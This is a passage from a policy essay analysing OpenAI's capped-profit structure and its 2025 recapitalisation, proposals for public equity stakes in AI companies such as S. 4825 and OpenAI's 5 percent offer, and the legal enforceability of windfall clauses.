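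A cap also changes which risks people want to take. Suppose the first investor can settle for 60 times the investment or bet on a coin toss that pays 150 times or nothing. Without a cap, the bet looks better because it pays 75 times the investment on average. With a cap of 100 times, the investor's average falls to 50, so the investor would rather settle. The nonprofit gets nothing if the investor settles, but the bet gives it an even chance of receiving the 50 times above the cap, so it would want the company to take the bet if it cared only about money.

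### The limit moves

OpenAI warned in the announcement that it might update the details "as the world changes". Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked what would stop the company from later raising the cap from 100 times to 1,000 times.

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI declined to disclose the cap on its returns, according to Fortune (2019). In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. If the increases compounded, the cap would be more than six times as high after ten years and more than ten times as high after thirteen. An investor whose stake grew more slowly than the cap might never reach it.

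In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would become a separate charity without control of the business. Officials in Delaware and California objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control but that the caps on investors' returns would be removed.

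### Ordinary shares and a warrant

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion. All these shareholders hold ordinary stock with no cap on returns.

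The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It pays off if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, a threshold equivalent to growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The further the price is above that threshold when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI has promised "significant additional equity" but has not published the number of shares.

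The Foundation's 2025 tax filing, which The New York Times obtained, gives some idea of the warrant's value. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's year-end figures of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The rights are presumably the warrant. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, though it had held its new shares for only two months.

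The OpenAI Foundation's percentage has since fallen. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* (2026). The new investors therefore received about 14 percent of the company. If the Foundation started with 26 percent and OpenAI issued no other shares, it ended with about 22.3 percent, worth $190 billion. *Vox*'s *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* put the holding at about $180 billion, which would be about 21 percent of $852 billion. A stock market listing could dilute the Foundation's stake again. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but had not decided on the timing, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026).

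Dilution reduces the Foundation's income rights but not its main control right. A special class of shares lets it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time, however small its economic stake becomes. Other shareholders can remove directors only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share voted and the Foundation objected, the other shareholders would have needed 90 percent of their own shares to reach two-thirds in October 2025, and would need about 86 percent after the March round.

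### What the nonprofit gave up

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate exactly what the nonprofit lost, because the company has not disclosed the caps. For the most that everyone else could have received, the table uses two invented totals, $1 trillion and $3 trillion. It gives the old nonprofit a 2 percent stake of its own, a figure Reuters reported in 2023. "Company value" means everything OpenAI ever pays to its owners. The table assumes that all the other owners reach their caps at the same time and that OpenAI issues no new shares, and it leaves out the warrant.

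| Company value | Old structure, caps total $1 trillion | Old structure, caps total $3 trillion | New structure, 26 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit receives far more under the new structure if OpenAI is merely a very successful company. It would receive more under the old one once the company's value passed about 1.35 times the total of the caps, which is $1.35 trillion and $4.05 trillion in these examples. The recapitalisation therefore reduced what the nonprofit would receive in the extreme outcomes for which OpenAI had designed the cap.

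The warrant returns part of it. Suppose it lets the Foundation buy as many shares as it already owns, at ten times the October 2025 price. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the share price would have risen twentyfold, so the Foundation could buy shares worth $2.6 trillion for half that amount. After that payment, its total would be about $3.9 trillion, still well short of $7 trillion.

Even a small chance of enormous success would have made the old claim worth more on average. If OpenAI ends up worth either $500 billion or $10 trillion, and the caps total $3 trillion, the old claim is worth more on average whenever the chance of $10 trillion is above 2.7 percent, or 3.7 percent with the generous warrant. The Foundation's charitable work might still be better off with a more certain $130 billion, especially if the money comes sooner.

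Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reaches a similar judgement without giving figures. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and lawyers at other nonprofit groups. They would be pleased if the shares and warrant together matched the expected value of the old claim, but they think this is unlikely. If the shares and warrant are worth less, they consider the deal a loss for the public.

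They also worry that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution, since it pays only if the share price rises tenfold. The old cap had the same fault, because the nonprofit's excess profits also depended on extreme success. And if the price on the last day determines the payout, as OpenAI's description suggests, a rushed release that raised the price for only a year or two would not help the Foundation.

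### The case for removing the cap

OpenAI restructured mainly to raise capital. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, made $22.5 billion of its investment conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, well above its revenue, and raised more than three times that amount in the March round. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal with Microsoft also lifted long-standing restrictions on raising money.

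The nonprofit could gain from this even with a smaller share, if the extra capital made the company much more likely to succeed. Suppose the old structure capped investors' total returns at $3 trillion, and OpenAI had a 10 percent chance of reaching $10 trillion under it and would otherwise be worth $500 billion. For the nonprofit to break even, that chance would have to rise to about 15 percent with the generous warrant, or 23 percent with no warrant. Such a rise is possible for a company that needs vast data centres, but OpenAI had already raised tens of billions of dollars with the caps in place.

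The capital argument also makes it harder to claim that the nonprofit gave up little. Investors lose nothing from a cap they never expect to reach. If they insisted on removing it because they wanted the profits above it, the nonprofit gave up something valuable, because those profits belonged to it. But investors may have had other reasons. Ordinary shares are easier to value and sell, and having a different cap for each group of owners would complicate a stock market listing.

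A second reason is timing. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, said the nonprofit now had a path to major resources before AGI arrives. Under the cap, it might have had to wait until investors had received hundreds of billions of dollars. It can now sell shares much earlier, but each sale reduces its claim on later profits.

Altman gave another explanation in a letter to employees in May 2025. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. In a competitive market, any one firm is less likely to make an enormous profit, so a cap costs investors little. The cap would matter most if Altman's forecast turned out wrong and OpenAI became dominant.

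Critics objected to the loss of control as well as the loss of money. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had serious misconceptions about its charitable focus. After the deal, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

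The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but they could not enforce their choice over the opposition of employees whose work the company needed.

### What two attorneys general obtained

American states rely mainly on their attorneys general to supervise charities. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California, so officials in both states reviewed the deal. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

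Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, spent a year on the review and hired the investment bank Moelis as her financial adviser. She and her Californian colleague Rob Bonta agreed not to object once OpenAI had accepted a list of conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and its approval is necessary for changes to the company's mission or a sale of the company.
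- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and a second Foundation director must leave that board within a year.
- The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers meet California's officials every quarter.

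These conditions gave the nonprofit much more than OpenAI had first offered. The December 2024 plan would have left it with no control and, according to press reports in January 2025, a stake of about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain puts that stake at 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation. Weissman had told The Markup (2025) that control alone was worth at least $30 billion. The nonprofit ended up with 26 percent and kept the power to appoint directors. Other critics, donors and Musk's lawsuit were also putting pressure on OpenAI, so the attorneys general may not deserve all the credit.

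None of the conditions restored the cap, and California Attorney General Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) does not mention it. Bonta relied instead on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The public cannot check that assurance without knowing the old caps and the size of the warrant.

The Foundation's control is also narrower than before. Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit used to manage the whole business and had reserved the governance of AGI for itself. Microsoft's licence, which once excluded AGI, now runs to 2032 and includes any AGI developed by then.

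The arrangement depends heavily on directors who serve both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. At the time of the deal, seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on both boards. In principle, they should dismiss themselves if the company neglects its mission. California requires annual training on their separate duties, which will help directors who honestly confuse the two roles but won't do much about those who side with the investors. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* feared that the for-profit company could end up making the decisions.

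### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken a promise to keep it a charity. He asked the court to remove both men, unwind the restructuring and order more than $130 billion repaid to the nonprofit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury in Oakland unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He argued that he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that he knew about the conduct in question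 by 2021.

The verdict form covered the time limits, and the jurors never reached the question of whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Two law professors had testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, which had created value for the nonprofit (roughly $200 billion, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

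Time limits on lawsuits make a profit cap particularly hard to defend. A critic who sued in 2019 would have had trouble showing any harm, since the nonprofit still owned everything above the limit. The harm grows with each small change, and by the time it is obvious, the deadline for challenging the early changes may have passed. Musk also had a commercial interest in the outcome because his company xAI competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers emphasized this at the trial.

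### Who could change the cap

The cap was a term in contracts between OpenAI and its investors. The nonprofit's board could agree to loosen it, and investors had no reason to refuse. Everyone else was supposed to benefit from the cap, but they were not party to the contracts and had no vote. In 2025 the board approved the recapitalisation unanimously.

Members of the public could write letters and sign petitions, but they had no general right to sue on the charity's behalf. Musk got to trial by basing his claims on his own donations to the charity, but he lost because he had sued too late. The attorneys general had much more leverage because OpenAI wanted SoftBank's money and could not safely complete the deal while they might challenge it in court. They used it to protect the nonprofit's votes and its powers over safety, but allowed OpenAI to remove the cap.

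The states will have less bargaining power if OpenAI no longer needs anything from them. California is entitled to 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker rights for its special shares or a move out of the state. California can then go to court, as it could against any charity that transferred its assets for less than they were worth. The notice requirement does not cover changes to the warrant, the only remaining part of the nonprofit's special claim on a windfall.

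## Public equity stakes: income, votes and vetoes

The OpenAI Foundation holds its shares as a charity. In 2026, American politicians and companies discussed several ways to give the public a stake in AI companies. Under the main proposals, the developer would give up shares and receive no guarantee in return. By contrast, the US government has paid companies in other industries for shares.

### Why shares matter more as wages shrink

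People who own little depend on wages for their part of economic growth. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, writing in September 2026, explain why the ownership of capital matters when labour's share of income falls. A simple calculation gives the basic idea. Let *L* be the fraction of all income that goes to wages, *Y* the total income of the economy, and *f* the fraction of all capital that a public fund owns. If the fund pays everything it earns to workers who own nothing else, then

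workers' income = [*L* + *f*(1 − *L*)] × *Y*

Suppose the economy earns 100, of which 60 goes to wages. AI then doubles total income to 200 but cuts the wage share to 20 percent, so workers earn 40, a third less than before. A fund that owned an eighth of all capital would bring them back to 60. It would have to own half to double their income along with everyone else's. A 5 percent stake in all the country's capital would add only 8, and most proposals cover only AI companies.

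Aran Nayebi's *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates how productive AI would have to become before its profits could pay for a basic income costing 11 percent of GDP, even if no new jobs appeared. AI would have to be roughly six times as productive as existing automation if the public received 15 percent of AI profits, about the current level, and about three times as productive if it received a third. Increases above half help less and less, especially if regulation becomes more costly, so a moderate public share achieves most of what a very large one would.

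In Nayebi's model, a tax on profits would work as well as shares, and votes play no part. The model works best when AI companies face little competition, because competition reduces the profits that fund the payments. A public fund would therefore profit from a monopoly that the government is supposed to prevent.

### Half of every class of share

The largest stake anyone has proposed is in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would tax AI companies in newly issued shares instead of money. Each company would have to issue enough for the Treasury to hold half of every class of its stock, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. A company that issued too few shares would owe enough extra to raise the government's stake to 60 percent.

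The tax would apply to companies that receive more than $200 million a year from certain AI businesses. These include the largest AI models (those trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations), AI data centres, the chips and other hardware in them, and advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest.

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the windfall clause so that one more dollar of profit could never make a firm poorer. The Senate bill has no such protection. A company worth $4 billion with AI revenue of $199 million would owe nothing. If that revenue were $201 million, its owners would lose shares worth $2 billion, even if the company was running at a loss.

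Because the Treasury would receive half of each class of shares, a founder could not keep control by giving it only non-voting shares. In the earlier example, the company has 90 non-voting shares and ten voting shares, six of which belong to the founder. The Treasury would receive 90 new non-voting shares and ten new voting shares, leaving the founder with six of 20 votes instead of six of ten.

Half the votes are enough to block any decision that needs a majority. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, promised the government "equal representation" on each company's board. The bill might give the government more than that, because it requires the fund's managers to elect as many directors as their shares allow. Under Delaware's usual rule, the candidates with the most votes win. Because some private shareholders never vote, a fund that always voted its half of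 the shares could often elect the whole board.

The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors through a special class of shares. The Treasury would apparently receive half of that class as well, so the two could deadlock over every appointment. The bill would also stop an AI company from sharing directors with any organisation that is not an AI company. That would end the overlap between the company's board and the Foundation's, which critics thought left the Foundation too close to the business.

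### The price of a stake that never shrinks

New share issues normally dilute existing stakes, as OpenAI's March funding round diluted the Foundation's. Under S. 4825, however, a company would have to give the fund one new share for every share it issued to anyone else, including employees. The fund would therefore keep its half permanently, although Sanders describes the transfer as a one-time tax.

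Other shareholders would pay for this protection. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first transfer, with the fund and the private owners holding $50 billion each. It then raises $10 billion from new investors, who expect shares worth $10 billion. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund still owns half, or $55 billion. The original private owners have $45 billion left, $5 billion less than before. They would break even only if the new $10 billion increased the company's value by $20 billion.

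Loans would not trigger the tax, so a developer that needed hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres would have a strong reason to borrow the money. Heavy debt would make it more likely to go bankrupt if revenue fell short of expectations.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million US residents. The payment would not be automatic because Congress would have to appropriate the money.

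The fund would also need cash. If all of it came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive the same $350 billion as the fund. By comparison, the Congressional Research Service cites a projection of close to $600 billion for all AI investment in the United States in 2026. The fund could instead sell 5 percent of its shares each year. If share prices did not rise, its half of each company would shrink to about 30 percent in ten years, and it could no longer block decisions on its own.

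Critics quoted in Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. But under the bill, a company that moved its legal home would generally still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States. The rule exempts companies with substantial business in their new country, and it would do little to stop researchers from leaving to start a new firm elsewhere.

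S. 4825 had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders will reintroduce a different bill in January to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that he also plans several other AI bills, but neither article lists the wealth fund among them. President Trump could veto any of these bills.

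### OpenAI's fund and its 5 percent offer

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed something much milder, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to Futurism, the fund could hold long-term investments in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and pass the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder points out that the paper leaves open who would pay for the fund.

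This omission makes it impossible to say which way the money would go. If AI companies gave the fund shares, developers would be paying. If the fund used taxpayers' money to buy new shares in AI companies, taxpayers would be helping to finance the developers. Either way, a fund that spread its holdings over many companies would own too little of each to influence it.

OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory". In August, it announced grants for 14 outside projects to test and develop them, but the fund itself was still only an idea in December.

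A more specific offer emerged in July. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, describes a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* adds that OpenAI executives spoke directly to Trump and members of his cabinet. They suggested that other developers could give similar stakes, and press reports named Anthropic, Google and Meta. None of the three is known to have agreed.

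At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent of its shares would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each US resident. If the government paid out 5 percent of that value each year, as Sanders proposes for his fund, each resident would receive about $6. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI wants its next investors to value it at $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth about $205 per resident, and the yearly payment would be about $10.

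The shares could become much more valuable, but dilution would limit the gain. If OpenAI grew to $10 trillion, a 5 percent government stake would be worth $500 billion, or $400 billion if OpenAI had sold new shares and diluted the stake to 4 percent. The government would not necessarily be worse off, because those sales might have paid for some of the growth, but it would receive a smaller part of any later windfall.

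The Fulcrum argues that 5 percent is too small and that a single gift would help only temporarily. It proposes that the government regularly sell ten-year bonds and invest the proceeds. Taxpayers would gain only if the investments earned more than the interest on the bonds. If the government borrowed $1 trillion at 4 percent and earned 7 percent, the profit would be $30 billion a year, or about $88 per resident. Taxpayers would bear any losses, whereas they pay nothing for shares that a developer gives away.

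OpenAI has not published terms for its offer, so it is unclear whether the shares would carry votes. Votes would make little difference in practice, because the Foundation, rather than ordinary shareholders, appoints OpenAI's directors, and a holder with 5 percent of the votes could not block a decision without many allies.

The White House had not agreed a deal with any leading AI developer by early December. *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) described talks about OpenAI in June. On 1 October, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump had ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies but, when speaking of taking shares in them, had said "I might." Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in the company. In November, Trump said it was "probably not too late"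 to take a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

### Intel's shares and US Steel's veto

The administration has more experience with other industries. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. The two best-known stakes, in Intel and US Steel, are almost opposites.

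In August 2025 the US government agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Much of this was grant money that Intel already expected to receive. The government has no seat on Intel's board, and it promised to vote as the board recommends on most matters.

A promise to vote the public's shares with the board strengthens the people who already run a company. If 10 percent of the votes always go to the board's side, opponents need more than 55 percent of the remaining votes to win a majority. An AI founder who holds 41 percent of the votes could win any majority vote with the help of a similar public stake.

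Intel agreed to the deal under pressure, days after Trump had called for its chief executive to resign. Trump has since claimed that the government made about $60 billion on the shares. That would be roughly $175 per US resident, though residents have no personal claim on it.

The US government holds a golden share in US Steel, a special share that lets it veto certain decisions but gives it no part of the profits. The Japanese company Nippon Steel accepted this in 2025 because it needed the government's permission to buy US Steel. The government can veto, for example, closing plants early, moving production abroad or moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

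The veto has already had some effect. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after officials warned that Trump would block it, according to press reports.

| Design | Income rights | Control rights | Consent | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4825 | Half of distributed profits | Half the votes in every class, plus board seats | Not needed, because it is a tax | Protected from dilution, but Congress could repeal it |
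| Public Wealth Fund | Investment returns for citizens | Little, with holdings spread over many firms | Depends on who supplies the money | Undecided |
| OpenAI's 5 percent | 5 percent of distributed profits | Little, even with votes | OpenAI suggested it | No known protection from dilution |
| Intel | About 10 percent of distributed profits | Votes mostly promised to the board | Given under pressure | The government can sell |
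| US Steel | None | Veto over a list of decisions | Given in return for approval of a takeover | Lasts while the government keeps the share |

### When the owner also writes the rules

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to regulate it gently. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10 percent, the public fund under S. 4825 would lose $700 billion, and each resident's yearly payment would fall by about $100. The companies could cite that $100 cut in advertisements against the rule.

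An essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, raises a similar objection to Sanders's plan. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that fund managers would promote Nvidia's chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. It adds that Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but doesn't seem to have pushed them towards greener policies.

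Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a referee and might favour the companies it owns over their competitors. A public stake in OpenAI but not in Anthropic would create this problem. Equal stakes in every leading developer would reduce it, which is one advantage of OpenAI's suggestion that its rivals contribute too.

Supporters of public stakes can reply that governments already have a financial interest in the companies they regulate. The federal corporate tax takes 21 percent of taxable profits, so the Treasury gains more from a profitable OpenAI through tax than it would through a 5 percent stake. The government still regulates banks and drug companies, whose profits it also taxes. This reply works well for the smaller proposals but less well for S. 4825, because few voters know how much corporate tax a company pays, but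 everyone would notice a smaller cheque.

Another answer is to separate the fund from the regulators. Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, argues from examples in the United States, South Korea and Singapore that a well-designed fund can avoid the conflict. The Hoover Institution likewise considers independent managers the key issue. Norway goes further by requiring its wealth fund to invest only abroad, so the fund owns no companies regulated mainly by the Norwegian government.

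S. 4825 requires its fund managers to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The directors they choose may put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders cannot sue them for doing so. This deals reasonably well with the managers' incentives, but members of Congress would still have to choose between a safety rule and a bigger payment to their voters.

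### Protection for companies, before and after a share sale

OpenAI's talks with the government came at about the time it filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Giving away 5 percent of the company would cost its other shareholders nothing if the deal raised the company's value by a little over 5 percent. Investors might pay that much more if they believed a government with shares in OpenAI would be less likely to restrict it or break it up.

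The evidence that investors like the idea is limited. Nvidia's shares opened 3.19 percent higher on the day news of White House interest in a stake came out, according to CoinGape's *White House Backs Trump’s Idea of a US Government Stake in Nvidia* (2026). But the shares had already risen the day before, and one morning's trading could have many causes.

The protection would also be unreliable. Trump already opposes AI regulation, so OpenAI has little to gain from him there, and a stake would not stop a later Congress from regulating the company or taxing it heavily. The danger to the public is that investors pay for protection anyway and then demand it. The government could discourage this by stating in the agreement and the share-sale documents that the stake brings no special treatment.

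A public stake in an AI company could lead lenders to expect a government rescue if the company got into trouble, which could encourage it to take more risks. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two privately owned American mortgage companies, could borrow cheaply before 2008 because lenders assumed that the government would rescue them. The government did rescue them, at a cost of well over $100 billion.

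Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. His office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it would not lose any money spent on them. But the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and people who relied on its payments would suffer. The ban covers only the fund's money, so Congress could still rescue a company with other money.

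A government might feel compelled to rescue a failing AI company even without owning any shares in it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a few large technology companies with significant AI businesses make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their collapse would damage pensions and savings across the country, so a small public stake probably adds little to the pressure for a rescue. A large stake could add much more if it encouraged developers to borrow instead of selling shares.

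### Who would cast the public's votes

The public cannot vote its shares directly, so somebody has to do it on its behalf. At US Steel, President Trump or someone he chooses holds the veto while he is in office, and two government departments take over afterwards. DeHaven also complains that the administration built its portfolio of stakes without approval from Congress.

Giving a government votes over a dominant AI developer would be more dangerous than giving it a share of the income, because of the risk of AI-enabled coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. A president who already commanded the army would gain a great deal from a say in how the most powerful AI system worked. Private owners who could refuse him might provide some protection.

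S. 4825 would give the votes to a seven-member commission. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of both chambers of Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commissioners could not own shares in AI companies or have worked for one in the previous two years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Every quarter, they would have to publish how they voted.

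These rules would make the commission more independent than an official whom the president could dismiss at will, but one party could still gain control of it. The Senate majority leader would draw up four of the lists and the Speaker of the House the other three, so a party that held the presidency and both chambers could fill four seats with loyal members and choose sympathetic independents for the rest. The bill gives every commissioner a five-year term but does not stagger the first appointments, so most of the seats could fall vacant at about the same time. The Supreme Court has also become increasingly hostile to limits on removal and might strike these down.

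Intelsat is a better model for this part of the design because its American majority needed other members' support for the most important decisions. A public fund could similarly be required to get agreement from a second body, such as a panel of state pension funds, before using its votes to change how a developer's most powerful system worked. The fund could still block dangerous decisions on its own, since a veto is harder to abuse than the power to give orders.

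An investor that owned half of every leading AI developer would be well placed to slow them all down together. In Gan's model of an AI race, a common limit reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than one firm slowing down alone. But S. 4825 might prevent the commission from imposing such a limit, because one clause forbids it to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. A judge could easily decide that this includes the speed of development. The clause is meant to prevent price-fixing, and it could still do so with an exemption for safety agreements.

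### Who counts as the public

All of these stakes are only for Americans. OpenAI's paper refers to "every citizen", and S. 4825 would support everyone in the United States. People elsewhere would receive no payments or votes, though they might lose their jobs to the same AI systems.

The Senate bill's argument for public ownership is hard to reconcile with paying only Americans. It holds that AI draws its value from humanity's collective knowledge, including books, songs and conversations going back generations, and much of that came from other countries. If the fund divided its yearly $350 billion among everyone in the world, each person would receive about $43 instead of about $1,020. The smaller payment would matter more to someone living on $2 a day than the larger one would to most Americans.

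American politicians answer to American voters, which explains the limit better than the bill's reasoning does. Other governments can create their own funds. Britain started one in 2026 with £500 million, about $10 per resident, to support British AI companies. But another country cannot order an American developer to issue shares. It can tax the developer's earnings within its borders, or buy shares at the market price, paying the developer's investors for part of the profits that Americans might receive free.

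Excluding foreigners from the fund's payments could also make the bargain less stable. Bostrom wanted foreigners to own shares in AI companies partly so that their governments would have less reason to race against American developers or sabotage them. Under S. 4825, foreign shareholders would lose half their stake to a fund that pays only Americans.

### What buys a say

Intel's arrangement, the Public Wealth Fund and OpenAI's 5 percent would give the public income and leave the controller in charge. S. 4825 would create shared governance if the commission stayed independent and the law survived in court. US Steel's golden share also gives an outsider binding power, but over fewer decisions and with no claim on profits.

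A golden share in an AI developer could require outside approval before the company released its most capable models, weakened its safety rules or sold itself. It would bring in no money but would affect those decisions more than OpenAI's gift of $42.6 billion in shares.

None of these arrangements is quite the deal that a dominant developer might accept. S. 4825 does not compensate owners for the votes or profits they would lose, so the government could impose it only while it was still stronger than they were. Nippon Steel, by contrast, accepted a veto in return for permission to complete its takeover. For an AI company, the equivalent might be an export licence, a supply of electricity or a large government contract. CoinGape notes that Nvidia does not depend on federal grants. Nvidia does need licences to sell advanced chips in China, however, and the government already takes a cut of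 some of those sales.

A proposal closer to a pact would give the public body votes and vetoes but no profits, the reverse of the usual non-voting share. The owners would keep their income under a contract promising to compensate them for any special tax on it. This would cost the owners much less than S. 4825 and give outsiders a comparable say. But it would leave most people without the income they might need if their wages fell, so the government would have to raise that money through ordinary taxes, which developers would pay along with everyone else.

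## Enforcing the promise in court

Suppose a developer signed a windfall clause many years ago, has just made $5 trillion in profit and now owes the public $488 billion. Even if the courts work and the firm would obey a final judgment, it may keep much of the money, because someone first has to win that judgment.

### A contract or an accord

Courts can enforce a promise only if it is legally binding. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and has no legal force. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. None of these promises concerns profits. Business Standard's *US AI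 accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

In December the companies and the White House agreed on deadlines for steps that include hiring an auditor by the end of the year and having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that missed a deadline might anger the president, but nobody could sue it for breaking the accord. It would risk a lawsuit mainly if it lied to customers or investors about what it had done.

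A windfall clause would be a contract. American courts have long favoured promises to charities, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause would bind a firm even if the firm received nothing in return. Courts in California and New York would want proof that someone had acted on the promise, but setting up an organisation to receive the money should suffice. English courts are stricter about gifts. The firm would have to sign a formal deed or receive something of value, though *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests that a small payment would be enough.

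### Who can sue, and what they can prove

The distributor, the organisation that receives the money, is the other party to the contract and can sue if the firm doesn't pay. The people who would benefit from its spending generally can't sue unless the contract gives them that right. The distributor could also agree to weaken the clause, much as OpenAI's board agreed to remove the cap on investors' returns.

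Giving everyone a right to sue would not help much by itself. In the $488 billion example, each person's equal share would be about $49 a year, and few people would hire a lawyer over that. A class action could combine their claims, but a single large recipient would have a much stronger reason to sue the firm.

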